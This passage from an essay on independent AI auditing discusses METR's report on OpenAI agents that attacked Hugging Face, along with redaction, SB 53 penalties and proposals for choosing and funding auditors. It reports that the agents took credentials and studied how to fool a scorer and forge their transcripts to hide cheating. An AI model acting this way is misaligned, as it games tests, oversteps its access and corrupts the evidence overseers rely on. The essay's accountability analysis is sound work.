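METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000, and it says its work relies on good relationships with companies. The researchers knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can return whether or not the bank liked her last report, METR needs an invitation, so it faces this pressure even when it isn't paid.

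OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information and used it to limit METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. It also removed some details of the main model's training and use. METR marked important deletions in the text and states on the report's first page that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR is easier to trust than OpenAI because it had less to lose if the deleted passages were published.

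### Where the accounts differed

The accounts differ mainly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report likewise says that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that by then the agents already had a way to produce the answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

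The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI didn't check how they had obtained their answers, so they could have submitted those answers and passed.

The two descriptions partly overlap, since the agents wanted to pass the test in both, but they suggest different dangers. The developer can replace the questions if agents steal answers, but agents that study how an examiner detects cheating and practise forging their own records threaten the evidence that an auditor would use in any other test. A developer that relied only on the first description might replace the questions and leave the forgery unaddressed.

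The accounts also differ in smaller ways. OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials, while METR writes that an agent found two working ones that day. These may be different counts of the same discovery. Outside investigations are useful partly because they produce discrepancies that someone can follow up.

### What a false account would cost a developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and had reasonable grounds for.

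A single penalty of that size would barely affect a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If a false statement protected a product launch worth $50 million, the penalty alone wouldn't deter the company even if discovery were certain. Losing the trust of customers, staff and governments would be a greater threat. But that loss also depends on someone discovering the false statement, and the law doesn't provide for an auditor to check.

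The good-faith exemption also helps a developer that never looked for a problem, because it can more easily claim that it honestly believed there wasn't one, just as the bank gains an excuse by not testing postal districts. Records of what a company tested, and of alerts such as the one on 27 June, are therefore useful to an investigator even when the published report is accurate.

### Who would choose and pay the auditor

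After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder, researchers would first establish what the models did and under what conditions. In a second stage, they would look for the cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI's terms covered much of the first stage but excluded the second, and nothing obliged the company to agree to either.

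In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which third-party evaluators would be *embedded* in AI companies, working inside them continuously. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

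An embedded evaluator could have seen the alert of 27 June when it arrived and asked why the run was continuing. METR came a month later and had to reconstruct events from whatever OpenAI could still find. But a voluntary commitment lets the company choose the evaluator, set the terms of access and end the arrangement if it becomes uncomfortable. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers every day may also come to see things as they do. To be independent, she would need a contract that the company couldn't cancel because of her findings, and the right to publish without its approval.

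The White House announced another voluntary scheme on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that hires a lenient auditor breaks no law. It may still make refusing an audit outright awkward, since each company has publicly accepted that an outsider should check its work.

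Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm caused by their systems. This gives developers a strong incentive to seek an audit and an equally strong one to choose a lenient auditor. Much would depend on how readily the attorney general withdrew the designation from organisations that certified too freely. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but companies can still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

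A state could charge every large developer a levy and use it to pay auditors that the state assigns. Developers would then neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly, as with factories in the Gujarat trial. The state would have fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat did, because few organisations can analyse a thousand long transcripts in a few weeks. Some of these organisations rely on developers for models and computing, so the levy would have to cover those as well as the auditors' time.
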